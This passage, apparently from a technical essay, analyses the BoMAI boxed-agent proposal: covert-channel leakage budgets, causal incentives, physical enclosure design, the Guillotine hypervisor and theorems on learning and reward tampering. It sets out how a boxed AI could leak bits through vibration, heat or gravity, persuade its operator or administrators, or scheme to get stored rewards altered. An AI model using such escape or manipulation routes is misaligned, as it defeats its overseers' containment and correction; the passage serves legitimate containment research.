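They therefore propose using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity. Whoever sets the standard for a system should decide how much covert transmission to tolerate, considering how long a message could be and how accurately it would arrive. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information gets out from those that fail only if information flows at a high enough rate. It also challenges Shannon capacity as the standard measure for covert channels. A small, fixed amount can compromise a box, which is a reason to state its budget as a total per episode, as Cohen and colleagues do, instead of a long-run rate.

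Even a strict cap on the total bits leaving the box limits some harms much better than others. Suppose an accomplice outside needs a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A message of *X* bits can take at most 2^*X* forms, so it can multiply his chance of guessing right by at most 2^*X*. Ten bits raise that chance from about one in a trillion to about one in a billion, which is still negligible. But if he needs a four-digit door code, ten bits can cut the 10,000 possibilities to about ten. One bit is enough if he already has a plan and is waiting to hear whether to go ahead.

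The agent's earlier episodes make the last case more plausible. The operator remembers what he read when he leaves each episode, so he can legitimately carry out the long part of a message. In a later episode, the agent needs to leak only the signal to begin. A small leakage budget therefore limits how much the agent can explain to someone outside during an episode, but not what that person might do if they need no explanation.

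### The loop back to the reward

BoMAI's safety argument requires only that the agent have nothing to gain, during an episode, from changing the outside world. This is a weaker requirement than letting no signal out of the box. Cohen and colleagues express it with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first directly affects the second. Within an episode, the agent's action affects the state of the room, which includes the operator, and the room affects the next observation and reward. The room and the outside world can affect each other only between episodes, when the operator can leave and return.

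Suppose that in episode 4 the agent recommends a company's shares. The operator types in the reward, leaves, buys the shares and makes money. He comes back in a good mood and rewards the agent generously in episode 5. The diagram contains this path from an action in episode 4 through the outside world to a reward in episode 5, but no such path to a reward in episode 4. BoMAI chooses its actions in episode 4 only for that episode's rewards, so it has no incentive to influence the outside world. An agent in the same room that cared about all its future rewards would have that incentive, so the walls remove it only if the agent is also myopic.

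The agent has no "actionable intervention incentive" on the state of the outside world, in the terminology of Tom Everitt and colleagues, from whom Cohen and colleagues take this style of diagram. An agent has an intervention incentive on some part of the world if a change there would bring it more reward. The incentive is actionable if the agent's own actions can make the change. A farmer gains from rain but can't cause it, so his incentive on the weather is not actionable. His incentive on the irrigation pump is actionable because he can turn the pump on. In the diagram, an actionable incentive requires a chain of arrows from the agent's action to that part of the world and on to a reward the agent counts. The chain alone is not enough, since the effect might be useless to the agent.

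For a box, the chain has an outward half, from the agent's action to the outside world, and a return half, from the outside world to the reward. Breaking either half removes the incentive, but the consequences for everyone else are very different depending on which half is broken.

Suppose an agent proves theorems and publishes each proof on the internet immediately, while a checking program sealed in with the computer gives the reward. The checker reads only the proof, and nothing outside can reach it or the stored rewards. This design cuts the return path from the outside world to the agent's reward, so the agent has no reason to manipulate its readers. But they receive each proof while the episode is still running. If a proof happened to show how to break a widely used cipher, the box would not prevent the immediate damage, even though the agent had not aimed to cause it.

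Now imagine a sealed room where a screen shows live share prices and the agent earns reward for predicting them. The outside world constantly affects the agent's reward, but nothing gets out of the room until the door opens. The agent therefore cannot move the prices, so it gains nothing by wanting them to move. Unlike the other design, the sealed room also protects the people outside during the episode.

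Noninterference while the door is shut guarantees the causal condition because it cuts the outward half of the loop. A bit budget guarantees it only if the budget is zero. If an accomplice can reach the stored rewards from outside, one bit telling the accomplice to start is enough to complete the loop. The causal condition doesn't imply any bit budget either, since the theorem prover could publish a million words per episode and still satisfy it.

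These relations suggest blocking both the outward path and the return path, although Cohen and colleagues state their requirement only for information leaving the room. Any real wall will let a few bits out. If nothing outside can reach the operator, the keyboard or the computer's memory until the episode is over, the agent has no use for those bits. They could still harm people outside, so blocking the return path cannot replace a good outer wall.

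The causal diagram describes the real room, but the agent plans with a world-model it has learned. Cohen and colleagues warn that "nice" properties of a causal diagram do not show that an agent in that situation will behave nicely. The incentive disappears in practice only if the agent's world-model also lacks the loop.

### What the door, the clock and the memory must do

The causal condition depends on BoMAI's rule that the episode ends, with zero reward for every remaining step, before the door opens. If the door opened even a second before the computer recorded those zeros, someone in the corridor could read the screen and reach the keyboard while rewards still counted. The episode must end first every time the door opens, even if a rescue team or a burglar opens it.

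It also matters that unused steps give zero reward. Rewards in BoMAI lie between 0 and 1, so the agent can never gain from the operator leaving early. If each unused step gave 0.5 instead, an agent that expected 0.3 per step, with 40 steps left, would receive 20 if the operator left and only 12 if he stayed. It would still gain nothing from events outside, but it would have a reason to drive him out, and its words would then reach the outside world sooner.

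An agent that expects a reward of 0.7 per step loses 28 if the operator leaves with 40 steps to go, so it has a reason to delay his exit. The fixed number of steps does not limit how long an episode lasts, because a step can last as long as the operator takes to type. Cohen and colleagues add a time limit only to ensure that an episode ends, but the limit also restricts how many bits can leak. At 1.4 bits per second, a one-hour episode could leak about 5,200 bits and an eight-hour episode about 41,000.

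The rewards must also stay as the operator entered them until the episode ends, or the agent would have a reason to get them changed. BoMAI runs on a formally verified local operating system with no connection to the outside. The operator can see the screen but cannot reach the hardware. Cohen and colleagues address tampering after the episode through the agent's prior beliefs instead of the physical box.

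### An operator who has changed sides

All of this must hold even when the operator is working for the agent, because the designers cannot assume he will resist its persuasion. Cohen and colleagues treat him as a possible sender when they argue for their limit of X bits. The noninterference test must therefore delete his actions from the purged run along with the agent's, and the guard must get the same results whether the operator types quietly or hammers on the wall.

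In the capacity formula, *S* is therefore the strongest signal a determined person can produce with his body, which may be far stronger than the hum of a computer. If he can raise the signal in the earlier example from a hundredth of the noise power to equal the noise power, the capacity rises from 1.4 to 100 bits per second, and an hour's leak grows from 5,200 bits to 360,000. A builder who tested the wall with only the computer running would miss this increase.

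Such an operator can still type a reward of 1 at every step, however poor the agent's work. Physical barriers can't prevent this, because his job is to enter the rewards.

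## Could such an enclosure be built?

The forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, which introduced BoMAI in 2019, had a comment thread for concerns about the box. One reader there would not trust a door with a switch to contain a superintelligent AI. Cohen responded by proposing nested walls, which Cohen and colleagues expanded into an appendix to their paper. Their 2021 paper repeats the design unchanged.

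They call the design elaborate but well within the budget of a nation or a large company. They give no dimensions or costs and leave at least one component as an open engineering problem. An engineer could therefore look for gaps in the sketch but not build from it.

### The layers

The operator sits in a glass room. A near-vacuum surrounds the glass, followed by a concrete shell, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete shell with a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that blocks radio waves. Every layer has an airtight door. The computer sits in the inner face of the first concrete shell with its screen facing the glass. The operator can read the screen, but the glass and the vacuum keep him away from the hardware.

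The operator types by blocking laser beams with his hands. Lasers on the concrete shine through the glass room to detectors, and blocking a beam counts as pressing a key. In the forum discussion, Cohen imagined a few dozen beams, perhaps with two blocked at once for each character. Thirty beams would give 435 pairs, far more than a keyboard needs. This arrangement is meant to ensure that only light passes between the operator and the computer.

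Pressure sensors monitor both near-vacuum gaps. If the pressure in either one rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation with the operator inside. The operator can leave safely by blocking one particular beam, which ends the episode, disarms the explosives, lets air into both gaps and unlocks the doors. Before the next episode, someone has to pump both gaps down again with an operator already in the glass room.

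The glass has to withstand ordinary air pressure inside with almost no pressure outside. The load is about ten tonnes per square metre, or more than 75 tonnes on a wall 3 metres by 2.5. A water tank window ten metres below the surface bears a similar load, so the engineering is demanding but familiar.

The explosives are harder to accept. Cohen and colleagues say the operator's job would be much less dangerous than a coal miner's or an astronaut's, but they give no false-alarm rate. Suppose a dangerous job kills one worker in 5,000 each year, and an operator works 250 episodes a year. For the operator's job to be no more dangerous than that, the alarm could go off by mistake at most once in 1.25 million episodes. Vacuum seals leak for ordinary reasons, so a builder would have to demonstrate that reliability before anyone went in.

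Making the alarm less sensitive would protect the operator but weaken the box. *How BoMAI Might fail*, a critical essay on the design, points out that a leak too small to trip the sensors could carry information. It also argues that the computer could interfere with the sensors and their wiring. A builder could address this with an alarm that goes off whenever a steady "all is well" signal stops, but then a broken wire would kill the operator. The essay misreads the design when it claims that no vacuum separates the operator from the computer, since the appendix puts one between the glass and the concrete.

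### What could carry a message out

Cohen and colleagues base their argument on three physical assumptions:

1. Information can cross space only by matter waves (vibrations, including sound), packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
2. The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only his body and clothes.
3. He cannot control his emission of any massive particles that pass through glass.

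They use these to argue, taking each carrier in turn, that a builder could stop the operator from sending more than X bits during an episode.

Vibration is the hardest thing to contain. Sound barely crosses the near-vacuum in the gaps, but unless the whole apparatus is in orbit, the glass room needs at least one solid support that crosses them. If the operator stamps on the floor, that support carries the vibration outwards.

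Their answer starts from the limited amount of energy a person can release in an episode. The second assumption rules out the one way he might release vastly more. The time limit rules out very low frequencies, because a vibration that takes a day to complete one cycle can carry very little information in an hour. Very high frequencies would take more energy than he has. The support therefore has to deal only with vibrations within a finite band. The same reasoning covers a few isolated thumps, or a carefully measured amount of heat sent down the support.

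The part of the support next to the glass weakens vibrations, and the part next to the concrete adds random vibration across the whole band, strong enough to mask whatever remains. Cohen and colleagues do not settle how to weaken the vibrations, but they suggest detecting the wave at one point and generating an opposite wave further along, as noise-cancelling headphones do. This could work perfectly in a support with no thickness, but in a real one the wave differs from one side of the support to the other. They would therefore alternate the cancelling stages with stretches that are long compared with their width, which even out these differences. If each cancelling stage removed 99% of the power, five stages would let through one ten-billionth of it.

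Packets of matter are easier to stop. Anything solid that leaves the glass room has to break the glass, which lets air into the vacuum and sets off the explosives. The third assumption covers particles small enough to pass through the glass without breaking it.

For light and radio waves, Cohen and colleagues rely on a Faraday cage, which they say blocks radiation "at the relevant frequencies". Engineers measure shielding in decibels, and specifications for secure rooms commonly require about 100, which cuts the radiation's power by a factor of ten billion. But a cage that blocks radio waves well can be much less effective against slowly changing magnetic fields, so a builder would need a list of the relevant frequencies, which the appendix does not give. Every cable or pipe through the wall also weakens the shielding, though BoMAI's box has the advantage of needing no data cable.

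The operator could also signal by blocking particles already passing through the room. He stops neutrinos slightly better than air does, so a sensitive enough detector outside could in theory tell where he was standing. Cohen and colleagues dismiss this because a person stops only about one neutrino every few years, a figure they take from Randall Munroe's book *What If?*. At a rate of one every three years, the chance that he stops one during an hour-long episode is about 1 in 26,000.

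They also consider muons, which interact with matter far more often, and propose either covering the outer wall with lead or trusting that nobody will set up muon detectors around the box. Lead of ordinary thickness would not do much, since a typical cosmic-ray muon can get through a couple of metres of it. Trusting that nobody will set up detectors is reasonable against a casual eavesdropper, but less so against an accomplice whom an earlier operator has briefed. A guarded perimeter seems better than either.

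Gravitational waves from a person's movements are far too weak for any known detector, and nobody could build a special one during an episode. But the list leaves out ordinary gravity. The pull of a 70 kg person standing five metres away accelerates an instrument by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, which is near the resolution limit of the best laboratory gravimeters. The operator might therefore be able to send a few bits by walking slowly back and forth. A builder who anticipated this could easily hide the signal by moving a heavy weight at random outside the walls.

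### A person, a server and a data centre

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the box can keep information about the operator's behaviour from escaping. Their energy bound does not cover the computer, which draws far more power than the operator does. The masking vibration does not cover it either, because it enters where the inner support meets the first concrete shell. The computer is already in that shell, so its hum has only the second gap to cross. A builder would have to repeat the damping and masking at that gap.

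In the forum discussion, a reader objected that the agent might use as tools not only the operator's body and clothes but also the computer, its power supply, the cooling, the air supply, and the input and output devices. The objection is practical because researchers have shown that computers with no network connection can still leak data.

Cohen replied that the computer and its power supply would sit in the inner concrete wall. The room would have no cooling, except perhaps ice on the floor, and an oxygen tank could go inside. He argued that a computer cannot move matter except within itself, and that the second vacuum and the Faraday cage would stop the sound and light it makes. The builder could also cap the computer's power, which would limit how much masking noise the walls need.

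The cap is the right idea, but the argument becomes much harder to make as the cap rises. A person gives off about 100 watts of heat, and a server that draws 10 kilowatts gives off 100 times as much. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the largest operational AI data centre at about 946 megawatts, nearly ten million times as much as a person.

A deliberately harsh case shows how this affects masking. Suppose all of the power goes into vibrations within a 100 Hz band, the support lets through one ten-billionth of it, and the builder will tolerate a leak of one bit an hour. The capacity formula then requires the noise outside to be about 520,000 times as strong as the signal. The table shows how much noise that takes, and how much ice would melt in an hour if the ice absorbed all the heat.

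| | Person | Server | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 100 W | 10 kW | 946 MW |
| Masking noise | 5 milliwatts | 0.5 watts | 49 kilowatts |
| Ice melted per hour | 1.1 kg | 108 kg | 10,200 tonnes |

Real computers turn very little of their power into vibration, so the true requirement in the last two columns would be much lower, though it would still grow in proportion to the power. The builder of a data-centre box could keep the noise at five milliwatts by weakening vibrations by a further factor of ten million, but the supports would have to hold up a data centre instead of a glass room. Such supports are thick, and the evening-out that Cohen and colleagues rely on requires supports much longer than they are wide.

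Heat is a worse problem, because the walls cannot simply block it. Two near-vacuums insulate the box like a very good thermos flask, so the computer's heat must either stay inside or leave through a path built for it. With one person and one server, the heat can stay inside, because fifty tonnes of concrete would absorb the server's output and warm by less than 1°C an hour. A 10 kilowatt-hour battery would run the server for that hour, so no power cable would need to cross the walls, and a moderately sized room holds enough air for one person for several hours. Cooling the concrete and recharging the battery could wait until the door opened.

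None of this works for the data centre. Its operators would have to pump heat out continuously and bring power in, so pipes and cables would cross every layer while the agent was earning reward. The coolant's temperature depends on how hard the processors are working, which the agent's choices affect. Engineers could run the machines at constant power by giving idle processors pointless work, much as Lampson's supervisor adds pointless disk operations. But in a 946-megawatt building, a fluctuation of one part in a million is 946 watts, the heat output of nine people. A large tank of water in the cooling loop would smooth out fast changes and leave only slow ones, which carry fewer bits per hour. That would probably reduce the leak to a low rate, but showing that the rate was below some X would be harder.

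How much this matters depends on how much computing the agent needs. BoMAI requires more than any machine could supply, so the question applies only to some practical approximation. Running a trained model usually takes much less hardware than training it, so a server-sized box might be enough to run the agent, but the agent also has to learn. A builder could train it on a larger machine elsewhere between episodes and keep only a small machine in the box. That would move the learning outside the box, and Cohen and colleagues do not propose it.

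### Can a proof hold against a better physicist?

The first assumption, that the list of ways information can travel is complete, is hard to defend. The reader who brought up the power supply also made this objection. A proof of physical impossibility holds only within some model of physics, and a superintelligent AI may well have a better model than its keepers. An unknown channel might be dangerous even if no person was listening to it, since it could move matter or feed into a known channel.

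Cohen argued that people can estimate how likely it is that a person or an isolated computer with a given amount of energy and power has no way to send information beyond the known channels. He thought this extremely likely for reasonable amounts of both. If physicists found a new channel, the operators would shut the agent down or change the box. He had first made a stronger claim, that an undiscovered channel would do no harm because nobody outside would know to listen for it, but he withdrew it as hasty when a reader objected.

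This approach is sensible, and it ties the problem to the scale of the computer. Physicists have watched people and ordinary machines closely for a long time without finding any new way to send signals. That is good evidence that none exists at small energies, but weaker evidence about what an agent could do if it controlled a billion watts and was looking for one. Confidence in the first assumption should therefore fall as the power cap rises, which also makes masking and cooling harder.

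Babcock and colleagues mention a similar fear, that an AI could choose computations that make a processor trigger some unknown corner case in physics. They think this may be unlikely, and worry more about ordinary flaws in software. Ordinary flaws seem the greater worry for walls too. The circuits that Thompson and Layzell evolved used effects that physicists understood but the experimenters had not allowed for. Ordinary gravity is missing from the list in the appendix for a similar reason. Babcock and colleagues also cite Schneier's law, that anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break. They want many independent experts to review a container for years before anyone relies on it, which is far more scrutiny than an appendix and a comment thread provide.

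*How BoMAI Might fail* questions the need for such good walls, arguing that a box of concrete and vacuum is useful only if the agent wants something that the box prevents. If the agent has no wish to get out, cardboard would work as well. But the agent's lack of interest in the outside world depends partly on the walls, which stop it from recruiting a helper before the episode ends.

The criticism still has some merit. An operator who has changed sides can give the agent the maximum reward at every step, so an agent that can persuade the operator gains nothing more by attacking the walls. The walls may therefore only have to be harder to defeat than the operator is to persuade, which is a much lower standard than withstanding any attack a physicist could devise. This argument applies to an agent that plans well for reward, but not to one whose world-model is wrong about what lies behind the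 walls.

### What engineers build already

Parts of the design resemble existing security practice. For example, organisations that handle secrets use one-way data links, in which one end of an optical fibre has only a transmitter and the other only a receiver. Such a link could bring material into a box during an episode without giving the agent a way to reply. It also rules out acknowledgements, so the sender cannot know what arrived, the problem Moskowitz and Kang found in their payroll system.

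The information barriers that arms-control researchers have developed for warhead verification come closer to the purpose of a box. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, and the owner does not want to reveal the design. The equipment takes detailed radiation measurements inside an enclosure and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. That limits the intended output to one bit, but the owner still has to trust that the equipment leaks nothing more, and the inspector has to trust that the result has not been rigged. The keepers of an AI box would have both worries. Their task would also be harder in one respect, because an AI agent might try to influence the person who reads the result, which a warhead does not do.

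Work on securing AI data centres has mostly aimed to keep thieves out. A 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines five security levels for protecting a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) write in *Guillotine* that a developer at level two or above keeps the weights only on servers, never on personal devices, and that at levels four and five the model runs in hardware that shields its computation from the rest of the machine. They object that the report gives no detailed technical designs and does not deal with a model that is itself malicious.

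Mickens and colleagues propose Guillotine, a hypervisor (a layer of control beneath the software it supervises) whose design also covers the processors and the building. On an ordinary server, the supervisor and the supervised program share processors, so information can leak between them. Guillotine gives each its own processors and memory, with no wiring that would let the model reach the supervisor's side. The supervisor can halt the model, read its memory, run it one instruction at a time or cut its power. To use a network or a disk, the model leaves a request in a shared area of memory, and the supervisor decides whether to carry it out. Mickens and colleagues want engineers to prove the supervisor's software correct, as researchers have done for some smaller systems.

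They define six levels of isolation. At the first, the model can communicate freely through the supervised channels. The second restricts its inputs or outputs, or logs more of them. At the third, it loses every channel but stays switched on so that people can examine it. The fourth cuts the power and disconnects all the cables, and the fifth damages the cables so that someone has to replace them by hand. The sixth destroys the equipment by fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse. The supervising software can move the model to a stricter level by itself, but only people can move it back. The supervisor's processors and the administrators' console exchange regular signals, and if these stop, the system goes to the fourth level. BoMAI's design has no level between normal operation and setting off dynamite, so adding the middle levels could be useful.

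Five of the seven administrators must vote to loosen the isolation, but three can tighten it. An AI would therefore have to win over five of them either to loosen its isolation or to stop the others from tightening it. If each had a 10% chance of giving in, independently of the rest, the chance that at least five did would be about 1 in 5,700. At 50% each, it would be about 23%. The chances may not be independent, because an argument that persuades one administrator may persuade another.

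Guillotine, which does not try to meet BoMAI's standard, lets a model exchange messages with the world while it runs and relies on a separate detector to notice bad behaviour. Mickens and colleagues treat that detector as a black box and trust it. They acknowledge that running a model this way would cost more, and suggest that regulators require it for the riskiest systems and limit the legal liability of companies that comply. Inspectors would visit, as in nuclear-treaty audits, to check the seals and kill switches and to look for new hardware that the model had persuaded a technician to install.

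Mickens and colleagues assume that training is over before the model enters Guillotine, and their defences include stopping it from changing its own code or the memory that holds its weights. An agent that learned in the box by adjusting its weights could not run under that rule. Its operators would have to either relax this protection against self-improvement or make every weight update from the supervisor's side.

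## How can a box remove the incentive to act outside it?

BoMAI's walls are meant to make escape pointless as well as difficult. The agent tries to maximize only the current episode's reward, and it cannot affect the outside world until the door opens. By then the operator has given all of that reward, so power outside cannot increase it. But even in a perfect box, an agent would still try to recruit an outside helper if it wrongly believed the helper would raise its reward. Cohen and colleagues therefore need a proof about what BoMAI comes to believe, and those beliefs depend on how it learns.

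### How BoMAI chooses its actions

At the start of each episode it runs itself, BoMAI chooses the world-model with the greatest weight, ν̂, and the policy that earns the most reward under that model, π*. It plans with ν̂ and follows π* until the episode ends.

An agent that always did this could get stuck. If ν̂ wrongly predicted that long answers earn nothing, BoMAI would never write one and so would never discover the error. Many reinforcement learners avoid this by sometimes acting at random, but Cohen and colleagues point out that random exploration fails in general environments. An agent that explored more cleverly, by looking for whatever would teach it most, would be dangerous. In the comments under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen explains that such an agent would have to try killing everyone to check whether doing so earned reward.

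BoMAI instead hands some episodes to the mentor, a person who chooses every action in that episode. It is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. Besides its weights for world-models, it keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, and it updates those weights only in the mentor's episodes. The expected information gain, IG, measures how far BoMAI expects a mentor-led episode to shift both sets of weights:

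IG = E[ Σ *w*_after log(*w*_after / *w*_before) ].

The sum runs over every pair of a world-model and a mentor policy, and *w* is the weight of the pair before or after the episode. E stands for the average over everything BoMAI thinks might happen in the episode. The mentor takes over with probability

*p* = min{1, η × IG},

where η is a positive constant that the designers choose.

In an invented example, BoMAI is certain how the mentor will behave, but has two world-models that predict different rewards for that behaviour. If each has a weight of one half, a mentor-led episode would distinguish them and yield one bit of information. With η = 0.5, the mentor then takes over with probability 50%. If the weights are 99% and 1%, the expected gain is only about 0.08 bits, and the probability falls to 4%. Once one model has all the weight, the expected gain and the probability are both zero.

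### What BoMAI learns

Cohen and colleagues prove four theorems about how well this works. All four assume that the true environment, μ, is among BoMAI's world-models and that the mentor's true policy, πʰ, is among the policies it considers (the Prior Support Assumption). This assumption makes the algorithm impossible to run, because a list long enough to contain a perfect model of the world has to contain simulations of the whole world. The starting weights must also have finite entropy, so BoMAI begins with a finite number of bits of uncertainty.

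**Theorem 1 (Limited Exploration)** puts a limit on how much BoMAI relies on the mentor. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the mentor takes over episode *i*, then

E[ Σ *p*ᵢ² ] ≤ η Ent(*w*) / ( *w*(πʰ) *w*(μ) ) < ∞,

where Ent(*w*) is the entropy of the starting weights. The proof uses the fact that *p*ᵢ is never more than η times the information gain. So *p*ᵢ² is at most η times *p*ᵢ times the gain, and *p*ᵢ times the gain is no more than the information BoMAI expects to get from episode *i* altogether. Added up over all episodes, that information cannot exceed the uncertainty BoMAI started with. These are expectations according to BoMAI's own beliefs, in which the truth has a weight of only *w*(πʰ)*w*(μ), so dividing by that weight gives a bound that holds in reality.

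A sum of squares can be finite only if its terms shrink to zero, so the mentor's episodes become rare, though they need not stop. If *p*ᵢ were 1/*i*, the squares would add up to about 1.64, but the mentor would still take over about 14 of the first million episodes and would continue to take over occasional episodes indefinitely. Cohen and colleagues suggest that many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor, or that its owners could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied, though they would then give up the guarantee of further improvement.

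The bound can also be enormous. If the true environment and the mentor's true policy each start with a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, and η Ent(*w*) is 100, the bound is about 10³². The bound would still hold if the mentor ran all of the first 10³² episodes.

The next two theorems concern prediction. Let *P*(*e* | ν, π) be the probability that the coming episode unfolds as *e* if world-model ν is true and policy π chooses the actions, given everything that has happened so far.

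**Theorem 2 (On-Human-Policy Optimal Prediction)** covers episodes in which the mentor acts. With probability 1,

max over *e* of | *P*(*e* | μ, πʰ) − *P*(*e* | ν̂, πʰ) | → 0.

In words, BoMAI's top world-model becomes as good as the truth at predicting what follows from the mentor's actions. To prove this, Cohen and colleagues show that a large error would keep the mentor busy. If ν̂ and the truth disagree about some outcome by at least ε, then seeing that outcome would shift BoMAI's weights noticeably, so it expects to learn something from a mentor-led episode. The probability of exploring is then at least

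min{ 1, ½ η *z*³ ε (1 − √(1 − ε))² },

where *z* is a floor under the weight that BoMAI gives to the truth, and a lemma shows that this floor is above zero. Since Theorem 1 drives the exploration probability to zero, errors of size ε must eventually stop.

That minimum is about one in 7.6 billion when η = 1, *z* = 0.01 and the error is 10 percentage points. BoMAI does not have the value of *z* either, so it cannot use a low exploration probability to work out how large its remaining error might be.

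**Theorem 3 (On-Star-Policy Optimal Prediction)** is the same statement with π*, BoMAI's own policy, in place of πʰ. It relies on a result from *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009). If a finite or infinite list of models includes the true one, then predictions from whichever single model currently has the greatest weight converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities for the entire future.

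The reason is easiest to see when every model predicts one definite sequence. The predictor ranks the models by simplicity and always uses the simplest one that has not yet failed. Each wrong model ranked before the true one either fails and is discarded permanently, or predicts everything that happens correctly. If the true model is *m*th on the list, the predictor therefore makes at most *m* − 1 mistakes about the next symbol. With probabilistic models, the proof is much harder and the conclusion a little weaker, because the predictor may keep switching between models forever without settling on the true one. This does not affect Theorem 3, because BoMAI needs only good predictions.

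Hutter's result applies to BoMAI's actual behavior, which mixes its own episodes with the mentor's. But once the mentor takes over less than half the time, any error about π* appears in the mixture at no less than half its size, so if the error in the mixture goes to zero, the error about π* does too.

**Theorem 4 (Human-Level Intelligence)** compares rewards. Let *V*(π) be the expected reward for the coming episode if policy π chooses the actions, and let πᴮ be BoMAI's overall behaviour, including the mentor's episodes. With probability 1,

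lim inf [ *V*(πᴮ) − *V*(πʰ) ] ≥ 0.

BoMAI may keep outperforming the mentor by any margin, but it falls short by more than any given amount only finitely often. This is because BoMAI picks π* when ν̂ predicts that no other policy, including the mentor's, will earn more reward. Suppose ν̂ predicts 70 for both policies and each prediction is within 1 of the truth. Then π* earns at least 69 and the mentor's policy at most 71, so BoMAI loses at most 2 by acting for itself. By Theorems 2 and 3, this maximum loss shrinks to zero.

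Cohen and colleagues call this result human-level intelligence because it holds for whatever task the operator rewards. They expect BoMAI to do far better than the mentor because it draws every conclusion its observations support, which people don't do, but this is speculation. Theorem 4 compares BoMAI with a mentor who starts from the same history, so if BoMAI ruined its prospects in episode 10, the comparison would be with a mentor who took over after the damage.

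### Rewards that someone could change later

None of these theorems covers the walls, so an agent could satisfy them all and still plan to influence the outside world. Because the agent starts with no knowledge of the room, it has to learn that acting outside earns it no reward. Experience should help, because whenever the door opens early, the remaining rewards are zero.

Experience does not help with another problem, which is what counts as the reward. The operator types a number and the computer stores it. Cohen and colleagues say that the rewards seem fixed by the time the door opens, but they are stored in silicon, which someone can alter. BoMAI might believe that its reward is whatever the memory eventually holds. It would then gain from tricking the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that eventually changes the stored number.

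Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, and compare two world-models. In the typed-reward model, the reward is the number the operator enters. In the stored-reward model, it is the number in memory some time after the episode. BoMAI can earn 0.7 per step by doing honest work, or spend the episode manipulating the operator, who then enters only 0.4 per step but has a 90% chance of later causing every stored reward to become 1.

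| Plan | Total reward predicted by the typed-reward model | Total reward predicted by the stored-reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 70 | 70 |
| Manipulate the operator | 40 | 94 |

As long as BoMAI works honestly and nobody alters the memory, both models predict every reward correctly, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged no matter how many episodes pass. If the stored-reward model has the greater weight, BoMAI chooses manipulation. Theorem 3 does not prevent this, because it guarantees good predictions only for the plan BoMAI follows.

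A reader of the forum post suggested a variant in which the agent writes something that leads people outside to run more copies of it, with the same episode ending in a high reward. The agent might do this on the chance that it is one of those copies. Cohen replied that this has the same form as the memory problem, because the operator would have to leave the room before anyone could run the copies.

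The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a theorem about the long run needs a special remedy. Whenever the agent acts on a plan to tamper with its memory, the two models predict different rewards, so if the plan fails, the stored-reward model loses weight. This can happen only finitely many times before the agent stops trying. Cohen accepted the point but wanted a design whose good behaviour did not come from dangerous trial and error. Christiano thought the theorem still fell short of that stronger aim, because many things besides memory could cause similar trouble.

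Christiano's argument assumes that no attempt to corrupt the memory succeeds. If one did, the altered record would be evidence for the stored-reward model, so it seems better for BoMAI to reject that model before it makes any such attempt.

### A prior that penalises memory

Data may never distinguish the two models, so the remedy has to be in their starting weights, or prior. Cohen and colleagues use a prior that penalises working memory used during an episode. While the door of the sealed room is shut, nothing the agent does can reach the outside world and come back as a reward, so a good world-model can pause its simulation of the outside world and compute those events after the episode. The stored-reward model has to compute what the operator will do outside, and how that will change the memory, before it can output the episode's rewards. This takes extra working memory during the episode,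 so the prior gives the model less weight.

To make this exact, Cohen and colleagues represent each world-model as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes divided into cells. The machine reads the agent's actions from one tape and random bits from another, so that its predictions can be uncertain, and it writes observations and rewards on a third. It also has two tapes for calculations, one with a fixed number of cells, ℓ, and one with no limit.

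The machine alternates between two phases. During an episode, it reads actions and writes observations and rewards, but it cannot move along the unlimited tape, so its working memory is essentially the ℓ cells. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape but cannot write any output. The true environment fits this format. The room can be in only a finite number of states, so a finite memory is enough to model it while the door is shut. The outside world may be arbitrarily complicated, but the machine can model it between episodes in as much detail as it needs, for example when the operator leaves, buys shares on the agent's advice and comes back in a good mood.

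In the simpler version of the prior, published in 2020, a world-model's starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of cells it needs and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, a rival that needs 20 more cells than the typed-reward model, and is otherwise equal, starts with 2²⁰ (about a million) times less weight. If the two models always make the same predictions, the rival stays that much less probable forever. A rival whose predictions differ could overtake if the data happened to fit it better than the truth, but the chance of this ever making up a factor of a million is at most one in a million.

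The 2021 version also counts the machine's internal states, because a machine could otherwise keep extra information there. Its measure of memory is

Space = ℓ + log₂ *S*,

where *S* is the number of states. Doubling the states costs as much as adding one cell, so a machine with 1,024 times as many states pays for ten extra cells.

The remedy depends on BoMAI planning with only its single most probable model. An agent that averaged over all its models would always give a little weight to the stored-reward model. If two plans earned the same typed reward but one also gave a chance of tampering later, a weight of one in a million would be enough to make the agent choose that one. In BoMAI, the stored-reward model has no effect on the agent's actions as long as another model is more probable.

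### The safety theorem

The proof needs a definition of a harmless world-model that can be applied without looking inside the model. Cohen and colleagues start from features, which are real-world quantities such as the number the operator typed or the number a memory cell will hold next Tuesday. A world-model models a feature if, for every possible sequence of actions, the probabilities it gives for the rewards match the feature's real probabilities. Maximising reward according to the model then means maximising that feature in reality.

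A world-model is benign if it models some feature that does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the current episode. In a sealed room, a model of the typed number is benign, but a model of the number in memory next Tuesday is not, because an outside event that the agent set in motion could change that number. A model that matches no recognisable feature also counts as non-benign.

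The theorem depends on the **Space Requirements Assumption**, which the proof takes as given. A world-model is ε-accurate if, for the policy BoMAI is following, its probability for any future event is within ε of the true one, however far ahead the event lies. The assumption is that, for small enough ε and with probability 1, every world-model that is both ε-accurate and non-benign uses more space than the true environment μ. The intuition is that simulating the room and the relevant part of the outside world takes more memory than simulating the room alone. The assumption implies that μ is benign, since μ is perfectly accurate and cannot use more space than itself.

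**Theorem 5 (Eventual Benignity)** then reads:

lim as β → 0 of *P*[ there is an episode *i*₀ after which ν̂ is always benign ] = 1.

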